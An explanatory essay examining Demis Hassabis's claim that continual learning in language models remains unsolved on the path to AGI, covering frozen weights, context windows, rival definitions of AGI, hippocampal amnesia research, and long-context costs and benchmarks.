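# Demis Hassabis on continual learning as an unsolved problem on the path to AGI

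## What Hassabis said in January 2026

Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge or skill from new experience without losing earlier learning. People do this every day, but the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini mostly do not. After developers train and release a model, using it does not change it. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that a technique for changing a model through use "has not been cracked yet". He also named continual learning among the breakthroughs probably still missing on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans.

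Kantrowitz recorded the conversation live at Davos. The Big Technology Podcast released the audio on 21 January as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (2026), and Kantrowitz published a lightly edited text on 29 January as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (2026). Hassabis earned his doctorate at University College London in 2009 with a thesis on how the brain recalls personal experience, *Neural processes underpinning episodic memory*. He then co-founded DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. On 5 August 2026 he became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Pichai and Hassabis (2026), in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, and Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, both describe the change as a move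 away from daily management.

### How a language model ends up frozen

A bookkeeper might use an AI assistant to draft letters to clients. On Monday the assistant writes that a client's financial year ends in December. The bookkeeper tells it that the year ends in March, and the assistant fixes the letter and gets the date right for the rest of the conversation. On Friday the bookkeeper asks for another letter to the same client in a new conversation, and the draft has December in it again.

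The reason is how developers build these systems. A language model is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple, connected processing nodes. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and together the weights determine the network's output for a given input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, until its performance improves. The model receives text as tokens, which are fragments ranging from a single character to a whole word. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts 100 tokens at about 60 to 80 English words.

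Training happens in stages, and most companies publish little about theirs. An exception is the Allen Institute for AI, whose *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training a model with 32 billion weights. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the model learned to predict text from about 5.5 trillion tokens, or roughly three to four and a half trillion words by Google's rule of thumb. Two shorter stages followed, one on material rich in mathematics, code and general knowledge, the other on long documents. These three stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised chips. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into a model that answers questions and follows instructions, took about nine more days. The team trained the model on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewards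 good outputs. They estimated the cost at $2.75 million, assuming two dollars per chip-hour. By comparison, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

After that, the developers stop adjusting the weights and release the model. It is then frozen, meaning its weights stay the same while people use it.

A model's output is a function *f*(*w*, *x*) of its weights *w* and its input *x*, apart from the randomness that most products add. Developers search for a good *w* during training. During inference, when the model is in use, *w* stays fixed and only *x* changes from one request to the next.

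*x* can hold only what fits in the context window, which is the text, images or other input that a model can take into account at one time, measured in tokens. This includes the user's question, the earlier turns of the conversation, any attached documents, and the reply as the model writes it. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a working memory, separate from the data that the model trained on. Windows have grown large. Olmo 3 takes up to 65,000 tokens, and Anthropic gives a limit of a million for its flagship Claude models, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. They are still tiny next to the training data. The text that Olmo 3 was pretrained on would fill its window more than 80 million times.

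This explains why the assistant used the bookkeeper's correction on Monday but not on Friday. On Monday the correction was in the context window, so everything the assistant wrote after it depended on an *x* that included the word "March". Researchers call this in-context learning, in which the contents of the window change a model's behaviour but not its weights. On Friday the window started empty and the weights had never changed, so the assistant fell back on the likeliest guess from its training. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) compares this limitation to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but can't form new ones.

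Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) show the same thing in a graph in *Learning on the Job*. They ran AI agents through 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank, four times each. Without memory between attempts, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded about a quarter of the time, and its success rate stayed flat from the first attempt to the fourth. The three work for a company that makes memory software for agents, so they have an interest in the problem looking serious. More importantly, they acknowledge that an agent that retains nothing between attempts has no way to improve across them, so the flat line only illustrates how the agent was designed.

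Developers still update a "frozen" model. They collect feedback, train it further on new material and release new versions, and they connect models to databases of recent facts. But they do this on their own schedule, and a new version will not normally contain what one bookkeeper said on one Monday. Some products now carry summaries from one conversation into the next, which could well be enough to get the Friday letter right. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) calls such summaries "a workaround, not learning", since they take up space in the context window and degrade with repeated condensing. Whether that is fair depends on what one means by learning, which is also a central question in the interview.

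### The answers, in order

Kantrowitz began by asking what had put to rest the previous year's worries that AI progress was tailing off. Hassabis replied that his laboratory had never shared them. He saw plenty of room left in existing techniques, including pretraining, post-training, and the newer practice of letting models work through a problem before they answer. He went on to list what was missing, but he was not arguing that the field had stalled.

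The list came in reply to a sceptic's complaint, which Kantrowitz put to him: a model can use a tool to search the web but will not remember what it finds. Was that a limit of large language models as such? "Maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs" before AGI, Hassabis said, and he offered candidates:

- continual learning;
- better memory;
- context windows that are longer, or rather, as he corrected himself, more efficient, so that the system stores what matters and drops the rest, as he says the brain does;
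- better long-term reasoning and planning. Later in the conversation he gave the example of a person who spends four years on a degree in order to have a better job in ten.

Hassabis named four candidates for one or two breakthroughs, but he introduced them with "things like", so four is not a firm count. The items also overlap. An assistant that could permanently learn from a correction would need less from its memory system and less room in its context window. But he listed continual learning and better memory separately, which suggests that he does not regard a good enough memory system as the same thing as continual learning.

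Hassabis left open whether scaling up existing ideas would deliver these abilities or whether they would take "really big, insightful innovations". If pressed, he said, he would probably choose the innovations. He had no doubt that large foundation models, the broadly trained models on which developers build products such as Gemini, would be a "key component" of any AGI. For him, the only debate was whether they would be the *only* component. He disagreed on this with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who by Hassabis's account considers them a dead end. Hassabis's view therefore implies adding continual learning to existing models rather than replacing them.

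Up to this point, continual learning was one item among several. Hassabis gave it more weight when he was next asked whether a system with many hard-coded parts could count as AGI. He said he was interested in hybrids such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which combines neural networks with a search procedure. He added that learning was almost a defining feature of AGI, that the "general" in the name meant general learning, and that for him learning was "synonymous with intelligence".

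Kantrowitz immediately replied that, if this was so, today's models had a problem, because they could look things up and work things out while the underlying model never changed. He said they had "goldfish brain", and Hassabis did not dispute the diagnosis. Kantrowitz's *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, which labels the speakers throughout, shows that the phrase was his, although heise online's news report on the interview, *Google DeepMind CEO*, presents it as Hassabis's own opinion of today's AI.

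He began his reply with "some clues". He thought the best earlier work on the problem was DeepMind's own: AlphaZero and its relatives, programs that learned board games without human examples. But he said that games are far easier than the "messy real world", and that nobody yet knew whether such methods would work there. For him, the question was whether his researchers could combine them with foundation models. Those models already learn during training, he said, but "we would love them to learn out in the wild", and he mentioned personalisation as part of that. Google had released a first attempt the week before, a feature named Personal Intelligence, which he called "baby steps". A proper solution would have to do more than place the user's data in the context window.

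### What has not been cracked

Hassabis's best-known phrase from that day, "has not been cracked yet", appears twice in the published article, with slightly different meanings. In his introduction, Kantrowitz applies it to the whole problem of getting AI to learn continuously. In the transcript, Hassabis applies it to "that technique", which he has just described as one that "actually changes the model over time".

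Hassabis could hardly have meant the broad version, that nobody had got any machine to learn continuously, because moments earlier he had credited his own laboratory with continual learning in narrow domains. The narrow version is a claim about large general-purpose models, and the natural reading is that a solution must change the model itself. Neither man used the word "weights" in this exchange, but Hassabis began his description with "as you say", which points back to Kantrowitz's complaint that the underlying model does not change. On this reading, continual learning would remain unsolved if the assistant got the client's year-end right on Friday only because the product had pasted a note into the context window.

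*Continual Learning in Transition*, a 2026 survey of the field by Hou, Zhang and colleagues, uses a broader definition of continual learning than the transcript does. It points out that classical research assumed that learning happens in a dedicated training stage before release, that its results reside in the weights, and that a training algorithm puts them there. The survey drops all three assumptions and also counts files of memories and libraries of reusable skills outside the model as places where a system can accumulate what it learns. Products already do some continual learning by this definition, though they had hardly begun by the one in the transcript.

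Hassabis also used the softer word "ideally" when he spoke of changing the model over time, and he was discussing how to build a good personal assistant. That is weaker than saying AGI is impossible unless the model changes over time. Any support for the stronger claim has to come from his earlier remarks about learning and generality, in which he did not say where in the system the learning should take place.

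### Three things under one name

Part of the difficulty is that "continual learning" covers several abilities, and the bookkeeper might want any of them.

The Monday correction concerned one user's client. Getting it right on Friday requires **remembering a user**, meaning that person's clients, preferences, past decisions and unfinished work. Such information often fits in a sentence. Much of it is private, and it is useless or even harmful in other people's conversations.

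Suppose instead that the tax authority changed a filing deadline last week. The assistant now needs to **take in new facts**. The new deadline applies to every user and replaces one the model learned in training. The model therefore also has to unlearn the old deadline wherever it affects an answer, without losing the thousands of deadlines that did not change.

Or suppose the bookkeeper spends a month showing the assistant how to find the one wrong entry in a ledger that doesn't balance. This ability can't be put into a single sentence. A trainee develops it through practice and then uses it on ledgers that look nothing like the earlier ones. This is **acquiring new skills**, and better performance on unfamiliar cases is much stronger evidence of it than being able to recite the lesson.

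Hou and colleagues make a similar division when they list what a general intelligence would need in a changing world, with separate entries for updating knowledge, accumulating skills and keeping memory across sessions. Experiments suggest that the distinction is real. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating the same small language model, Qwen3-8B, and concludes that continual learning "is not a single capability". To test new skills, the experimenters took the model through three unrelated subjects in turn: using software tools, answering questions about finance, and biology. To test new facts, they collected statements that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. They also collected statements that had not changed, to check whether the updates damaged other knowledge.

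Different methods did well on the two tests. One that only rewrites the model's instructions raised its finance score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain when the model moved on to biology. Only one method, which trains the model while keeping it close to its earlier behaviour, finished all three subjects at or above its starting level. But methods of that kind struggled to replace outdated facts, perhaps because staying close to earlier behaviour preserves old errors as well as old skills. Reinforcement learning handled the changed facts best, though it was sensitive to noisy rewards. The model has only 8 billion weights, a quarter as many as Olmo 3, and larger models may behave differently. The study also did not test whether a model can remember a user. Still, it gives a reason to be wary of any claim to have solved continual learning in general.

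Hassabis discussed continual learning in all three senses within a few answers. He offered AlphaZero, which acquired a skill, as a clue, and described Personal Intelligence, which involves remembering a user, as baby steps. When he explained what makes intelligence general, he asked whether a system can learn new knowledge in any domain, which includes both facts and skills. He said the technique had not been cracked directly after his remarks about the personal assistant. He had given his reason for thinking that AGI depends on learning earlier, and it had nothing to do with remembering a user.

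## Whether general intelligence requires learning after training

Hassabis did not set out his reasoning step by step, but his answers to Kantrowitz contain an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. An AGI has all the cognitive capabilities that humans have.
2. One of those capabilities is learning from experience throughout life.
3. Language models do not learn in this way once developers have released them.
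4. So today's language models are not AGI.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the argument doesn't single out learning. By the first premise, an AI that lacks *any* human capability falls short of general intelligence, so the same argument would work for long-term planning.

Hassabis needs his further claim that learning is "synonymous with intelligence" to show that it matters more than the rest, and that claim needs separate support. Taken literally, it is hard to accept. A bookkeeper with thirty years' experience who has stopped learning can still be very good at the job. A frozen model is also the product of an enormous amount of learning, all of it in the past. Someone could agree that intelligence has to come from learning and still deny that the learning has to continue.

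Hassabis bases part of his case on the word "general", which he takes to mean general learning. The history of the term AGI supports this reading. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces the term to a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud, who wrote of systems that can "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge". Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, which described such systems as learning to solve problems that they "didn't know about at the time of their creation". Learning after creation was therefore part of the idea long before modern chatbots, and was not added to exclude them. This is good evidence about what the term meant, but it can't show that a system without this ability would lack intelligence.

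### How high Hassabis sets the bar

Hassabis told Kantrowitz that an AGI must exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all". He included the highest levels of creativity, such as coming up with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or a new genre of art, as Picasso did. He also included physical intelligence, which athletes have and robots mostly lack. He thought the systems of January 2026 were "nowhere near" this standard.

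Kantrowitz suggested that a machine with all these abilities would be a superintelligence. Hassabis disagreed, because individual people had done each of these things with a human brain. He reserved "superintelligence" for what no brain can do, such as thinking in 14 dimensions.

This reply is only partly convincing. Einstein did not paint like Picasso, and nobody has had every human ability at its peak. A single system that did would surpass any person who has lived. But Hassabis also said that an AGI should "potentially" be able to do such things in every domain, and he repeatedly referred to the brain's architecture. The same kind of brain can become a physicist's or a painter's, depending partly on what the person learns over a lifetime. If this is what makes human intelligence general, learning is more than one item on the list, because it produces many of the others.

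That is probably the best argument for his stronger claim, though he did not spell it out. But it is incomplete, because developers might be able to produce all those abilities during training.

### Rival definitions of AGI

Much of the public disagreement is about the first premise. Kantrowitz reminded Hassabis that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in late 2025 that AGI was under-defined and that he wished everybody could agree the field had "whooshed by" it and was moving towards superintelligence. "I'm sure he does wish that, but absolutely not," Hassabis replied. He objected to turning AGI into a marketing term and said it had always had a scientific definition.

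OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further than Altman on 3 September 2026, when the company released its model GPT-6 Astra. "I think we're there," he said, as quoted in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026). He was giving his own opinion rather than a formal declaration, and he left readers to decide for themselves. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reproduces remarks from another outlet in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

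Claims about what AGI requires are difficult to test if AGI is a spiritual concept. OpenAI's charter, quoted by Franzen (2026) in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, defines it more firmly as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Constantin defines it differently, as systems that are generally smarter than humans. Neither definition mentions learning. Under the charter's definition, a frozen model could be AGI, and learning after release would matter only as far as the work required it.

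Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that "AGI" has no precise meaning and that people mostly define it to suit their own economic arrangements. They quote OpenAI's charter as an example, but the same suspicion applies to Hassabis. He heads a laboratory and boasts of its "deep and rich research bench", so a definition that today's products don't meet and that requires more breakthroughs suits him. Still, the definition that suits him commercially could also be the better one.

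Two groups of researchers have tried to make AGI measurable. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult". The definition explicitly does not require the combined expertise of all such adults and leaves out physical skills. The paper's test adapts a standard psychological model of human abilities, derived from more than a century of research on cognitive tests. The test has ten components worth 10 points each, and a score of 100% means AGI.

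Hendrycks and colleagues count long-term memory storage as one component of general intelligence and describe it as the capability to "continually learn new information". It includes remembering the gist of a story, carrying out a learned procedure when told its name, and applying a person's corrections "consistently and unprompted over time".

| | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
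| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Total for all ten components | 27% | 57% |

On this scale, a model with full marks in everything except storage would score 90%. Continual learning is therefore necessary for AGI, but only because Hendrycks and colleagues included it in their definition. They weighted the ten components equally to favour breadth, and the test does not show that storage contributes exactly a tenth of intelligence. The scores, which are for older models, show that progress was uneven between 2023 and 2025, when mathematics reached the maximum score and storage did not improve.

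In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues published a framework that also divides cognition into ten faculties, with learning and memory listed separately. They define learning as the ability to acquire knowledge, skills or understanding, and memory as the ability to store and retrieve information over time. They propose comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. A system could then score above the median person in every faculty and still be far less capable than Einstein.

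They report no scores for real systems, and the profiles they show are hypothetical. They find large gaps in the existing tests for some areas, including learning. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to help build the missing tests.

The two frameworks differ most on what a test should measure. Burnell and colleagues judge what a system accomplishes, regardless of how, and they want to test the whole product with its built-in tools. They admit that this has an awkward consequence, a bit like concluding that a calculator makes people more intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether a system has the underlying ability, and they worry that it could pass some tests through "compensatory strategies".

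If the assistant gets Friday's letter right only with a pasted note, Burnell and colleagues would still count that as a success. Hendrycks and colleagues would have reason to ask whether the note was making up for a missing ability. Hassabis seems to agree with both sides. He would prefer that the model itself change, but his definition depends only on what a system can *exhibit*. Under that definition, the third premise would be false if notes let a frozen model do everything that human learning does.

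### People who cannot form new memories

The second premise looks safe, since people learn throughout their lives. It is less clear whether they would stop being intelligent if they could no longer learn.

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed parts of both temporal lobes from a 27-year-old man, Henry Molaison, to treat his epilepsy. These included much of the hippocampus, a brain structure that people need to form lasting memories of events. Molaison formed almost no such memories for the remaining 55 years of his life. But he could still reason and hold a conversation, and two years after the operation he scored 112 on an IQ test, slightly above his score before it.

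An AI with Molaison's profile would not be AGI by Hassabis's definition, because it would lack a capability that humans normally have. Molaison's case therefore does not refute the second premise. But few people would say that Molaison had no general intelligence, so his case does count against the claim that learning and intelligence are the same thing, at least if learning means forming lasting memories of facts and events.

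He could still learn some things, so he is not an example of intelligence without any learning. When the psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace a star that he could see only in a mirror, he improved over three days, even though he did not remember having tried it before. He had also learned normally for 27 years before the operation, much as a language model learns before release. And he depended on other people's care for the rest of his life, so the ability he had lost was important.

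Hassabis studied patients with similar damage for his doctorate. In 2007 he, Dharshan Kumaran, Seralynne Vann and Eleanor Maguire published *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*. They tested five people with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain, and ten healthy people of similar age, education and IQ. The researchers read out short cues, such as lying on a beach in a tropical bay, and asked each person to imagine the scene and describe it in as much detail as possible. They scored the descriptions for content, vividness and how well the parts fitted together in space.

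Four of the five patients did markedly worse than the healthy group, and the scenes they imagined were fragmented. One man imagining a beach could hear seagulls and feel sand between his fingers, but could see only blue. The task didn't require anyone to recall a particular event, so a failure to remember the past did not obviously explain the result. Hassabis and his colleagues proposed that the hippocampus helps to assemble the coherent scenes people need both to relive an event and to imagine one.

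Later descriptions have made the finding sound stronger than it was. In a conversation that McDowell (2026) introduced for Stanford's business school, Jennifer Aaker said that the patients had lost the ability to construct "any rich mental scene" and that "to imagine you have to have lived". But one of the five patients imagined scenes about as well as the healthy group. In 2010 Larry Squire and colleagues reported that their own patients with hippocampal damage could imagine future events normally, and the two research teams disagreed about why.

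The study suggests that a mind that can't store new experiences may also lose some of its power to imagine. This might support Hassabis's argument if the memory loss caused the loss of imagination, but the study doesn't show that it did, and damage to the same structure could explain both. There is even less reason to expect memory and imagination to be linked in a machine built differently from a brain. A frozen language model can describe a tropical beach at any length, even though it won't remember the description in the next conversation.

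### The argument from work

A more practical argument doesn't depend on what intelligence is. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, in which he called the lack of continual learning a huge bottleneck. He had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools for his podcast, for tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated the models about five out of ten at these, but had no good way to improve them. A human editor might also start at five, but would notice what worked, learn the boss's taste, and improve within months.

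Patel compared the situation to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A beginner tries to play and fails. The teacher sends the student away, writes down what went wrong, and gives the notes to another beginner. Nobody learns to play from reading the notes, however good they become. Patel argued that people are valuable workers mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise.

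If Patel is right, a system that can't improve on the job will struggle to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Learning would then matter even under the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which doesn't mention it. This is a better argument for prioritizing continual learning than any based on the meaning of "general", because people can check it one job at a time.

In *Thoughts on AI progress* (December 2025), Patel argued that teaching models skills beforehand would not remove the need for learning after training. AI companies were paying for training exercises in which models practised particular office tasks, such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet. Patel thought this was hard to reconcile with the idea that AGI was close, since a system that learned as people do would not need such exercises. He gave the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot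 on a slide is a certain type of cell. Developers could train a model to do that, but every laboratory has its own version of the task, every job contains many such tasks, and nobody is going to build a separate training programme for each.

He also expected continual learning to improve gradually, with early versions well short of what people can do. That makes it less of a yes-or-no test than it appears in the four-step argument.

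Patel's argument is weaker for jobs in which more of the necessary knowledge is already written down. In programming, a new engineer or a model can read the existing code, run the tests and see at once whether a change works. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, without having worked on the project before. But an editor's sense of what one podcaster finds funny isn't written down. Patel's evidence was also limited to his own experience with the models of early 2025, so it can't show how many jobs resemble his.

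### What frozen models have achieved

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The proof is 17 million lines long. Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

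Lean's users checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separate programs checked the logic. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably their most difficult mental endeavour.

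Claude's weights are frozen after training, although Anthropic may have switched to newer versions during the work. Its part in the proof is strong evidence against the claim that serious intellectual work requires weights that change during use. Anyone who takes "synonymous with intelligence" literally has to explain why Claude's contribution does not count as intelligence.

However, the work built on earlier results. In August, Anthropic described an attempt in which Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found a new result about the zeta function, which the hypothesis concerns. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) mentions another partial result by AI that came before the full proof. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports Alpöge's own timeline, which starts with an announcement by OpenAI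 on 6 October and ends on 16 November.

The work required some way to carry what was learned from one step to the next. Alpöge could remember some of it, but much of the rest must have been kept in files. Even at one token per line, the finished proof would fill a million-token context window 17 times over, so Claude can't have had all of it in context at once.

Mathematics suits this arrangement unusually well. Once Lean has verified an intermediate result, a model can use it without a record of how anyone found it. The trainee's feel for where a ledger is likely to be wrong isn't made up of separate results that can be checked and reused in this way. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods to generalise to "anything you can definitely test". That would include a lot of work, but Patel's complaint was mostly about work that nobody can test so definitively.

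Human guidance is not always so important. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely autonomously, took 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Human mathematicians had already found the proof, and Claude's job was to put it into a form that a computer could check. This shows that a frozen model can keep a very long project on course, but not that it can find the central idea.

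### The Einstein test

In January, ten months before the Riemann proof, Hassabis said that an AGI would have to do more than solve "a math equation or a conjecture". It would have to come up with a breakthrough conjecture of its own, which he called much harder. The proof settles a question that Bernhard Riemann asked, so Hassabis could say that it falls short without changing his standard.

The line between solving and inventing is less clear in practice. In the letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge writes that he directed the work towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. He credits Claude with a step in the construction that he expected to astonish other mathematicians. That sounds like invention, even if someone else posed the question. It is hard to judge how much of the proof amounts to a new theory, because nobody has a readable version.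 Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop", passed 250,000 pages.

Physics is closer to what Hassabis had in mind. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists a candidate framework for quantising gravity among the results AI systems helped produce that November. This is at least the right kind of result, since reconciling gravity with quantum theory is a central open problem in physics. But a theory of nature needs more than a valid proof, and VentureBeat reports that humans still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

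Hassabis has proposed a cleaner way to find out, which he calls the Einstein test. Developers would train a system only on what people knew up to a certain year and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which he completed in 1915. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon'*, gives the cut-off as 1911, while other reports put it about a decade earlier. With the earlier date, the system would also have to discover special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905 and on which the general theory builds.

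Passing the test would be remarkable, but a failure would be harder to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than the trillions of words developers now use, so the system might fail for lack of data rather than lack of imagination. Developers would also have to keep all later physics out of the training material.

The test measures invention and may tell us little about continual learning. Between 1911 and 1915, Einstein had to learn the mathematics of curved space, which his friend Marcel Grossmann helped him find and master. But mathematicians had published it by 1901, so a model with the 1911 cut-off could have it in its weights from the start. The model would still need to keep track of years of false starts, though the Riemann proof suggests that files might be enough for that.

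A frozen model could therefore pass the Einstein test and still repeat its mistake on Friday by writing December in the bookkeeper's letter. Hassabis would have to say it was not AGI, because he requires AGI to have all human capabilities. Under OpenAI's charter, whether it was AGI would depend on how much valuable work it could do despite forgetting the correction.

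## What current systems do instead

Developers have several ways of making up for frozen weights. Most leave the weights *w* alone and change the input *x* instead. Software stores the bookkeeper's correction outside the model and copies it into the context window when it looks relevant. The exception is training a new version, which changes *w* for every user at once.

Hassabis discussed these methods on 29 April 2026 in an interview with Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator. In the recording, Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, Tan said that AI products keep running on the same weights and that people are "cobbling it together with duct tape". He gave the example of "dream cycles", in which software goes through an agent's records overnight and tidies its notes. Hassabis agreed with the duct tape description and said the usual practice was to "shove it all in the context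 window", which he found "a bit unsatisfactory".

Hassabis compared the context window to human working memory, which holds about seven digits. A model's window can hold a million tokens or more, but developers use it to store everything, including unimportant or wrong information. He called this "pretty brute force". He did not think a much bigger window would solve the problem, because even a machine that could store tens of millions of tokens perfectly would still have to find the one item relevant to the current decision, which he described as "non-trivial".

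### Keeping everything in the window

The most direct substitute for continual learning is a long context window. As long as a conversation fits, the product passes all of it to the model with each new request, so nobody has to choose which parts to keep. However, a correction the user makes lasts only as long as that conversation.

GPT-6 Astra accepts 1,050,000 tokens, according to OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra*. If the bookkeeper and the assistant exchange 5,000 words of text a day, 20 days a month, they would need six to eight months to fill that context window. Tan told Hassabis that a million tokens seemed plenty, and he is right about text such as letters to clients.

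Hassabis answered with video. If an assistant naively recorded every token of a live feed, he said, a million tokens would last only about 20 minutes. He had in mind an assistant that understands what has been going on in someone's life over a month or two. His figure implies:

- 1,000,000 ÷ 20 = 50,000 tokens a minute;
- 50,000 × 60 × 16 = 48 million tokens for a 16-hour waking day;
- 48 million × 30 = 1.44 billion tokens for a month.

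That is 1,440 full windows. Even a ten-million-token window, a size Hassabis also mentioned, would fill up in three hours and 20 minutes. A real product would not keep every frame, since most video frames look much like the one before. But it would need a way to decide which frames to drop, and Hassabis thinks that is missing.

Waiting for bigger context windows may not help much either. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a Google technical report, lists two million tokens for the older Gemini 1.5 Pro and one million for its successors. AI Toolbox, a third-party guide, lists 1,048,576 tokens for the Gemini 4 models of late 2026, and only 32,000 for free users of the Gemini app.

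### What a long window costs

Part of the reason is that most language models use a mechanism called attention. To process a token, the model compares it with every earlier token in the window, scores each of those for relevance, and mixes in information from the ones with high scores. The first token has no earlier tokens to be compared with and the thousandth has 999, so *n* tokens require about *n*²/2 comparisons in each layer of the network that uses full attention.

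A thousand tokens therefore need about half a million comparisons per layer. A million tokens need about 500 billion, which is a million times as many for a text a thousand times as long. Hassabis's month of video would take roughly a billion billion comparisons per layer.

One remedy is to limit how far back tokens can look in some of a model's layers. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* describes an openly released model with 31 billion weights that uses this approach. In its local layers, each token attends only to the nearest 1,024 tokens, while its global layers cover the whole window. *Gemma 4*, a technical primer, explains that the work in a local layer grows with *n* times the length of that short span instead of with *n*². At the model's limit of 256,000 tokens, a global layer makes about 125 times as many comparisons as a local one.

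The global layers still need as much computation as before, so this reduces the total without changing how it grows with context length. They are also the only layers that give the model direct access to a correction made 50,000 tokens ago. To save memory in these layers, the designers merged the keys and values, two sets of numbers that models normally store separately for every token.

Companies can also save by reusing stored results when a request begins with the same text as an earlier one, a technique known as caching. OpenAI charges developers $10 for a million fresh input tokens and $1 for a million cached ones, and doubles both rates when a request exceeds 272,000 tokens. If the bookkeeper's correspondence had grown to a million tokens, each new question would cost $20 without a cache or $2 with one, plus the charge for the model's answer. The caches on the price list in Anthropic's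 *Claude Fable 5* expire after five minutes or an hour, so Friday's first question would be charged at the full rate.

Twenty dollars is a lot to spend on finding out which month one client's financial year ends. A subscriber would not see this bill, but it helps explain why chat products do not feed the model everything a user has ever written.

### How well models use what is in the window

The price would matter less if the answer were reliably right. Two tests measure different parts of this.

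MRCR, a test from OpenAI, consists of long artificial conversations in which a user asks for many short pieces of writing. The version below includes eight identical requests in each conversation, such as eight requests for a poem about the same animal. The model must then reproduce the reply to one of them, such as the sixth. This is reasonably similar to the bookkeeper's problem, where December may appear in several letters and March in one remark, and the model has to pick the right passage out of many similar ones.

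GraphWalks fills the model's context window with a list of links between points in a network. In the harder form, the model must follow links outwards from one point and name the points it reaches. The score, from 0 to 100, falls for points the model misses and for points it names wrongly.

The MRCR scores come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The GraphWalks scores come from Agentpedia's summary of a document that Anthropic published in June 2026.

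| Test and length of input | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| MRCR, 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | GPT-5.6 Sol: 91.5% | GPT-6 Astra: 100% |
| MRCR, 512,000 to 1 million tokens | GPT-5.6 Sol: 73.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 96.3% |
| GraphWalks, 256,000 tokens | Claude Opus 4.8: 85.9 | Claude Mythos 5: 91.1 |
| GraphWalks, 1 million tokens | Claude Opus 4.8: 68.1 | Claude Mythos 5: 79.4 |

These are companies' own results on artificial tasks, and OpenAI gives no MRCR scores for its competitors. Still, GPT-6 Astra has nearly solved the problem of finding one passage among near-copies, at least in this form. Scores were much lower earlier in the year. BestHub's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* lists 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 25.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The page is inconsistent about the lengths tested, so these scores are useful mainly for showing the direction of change.

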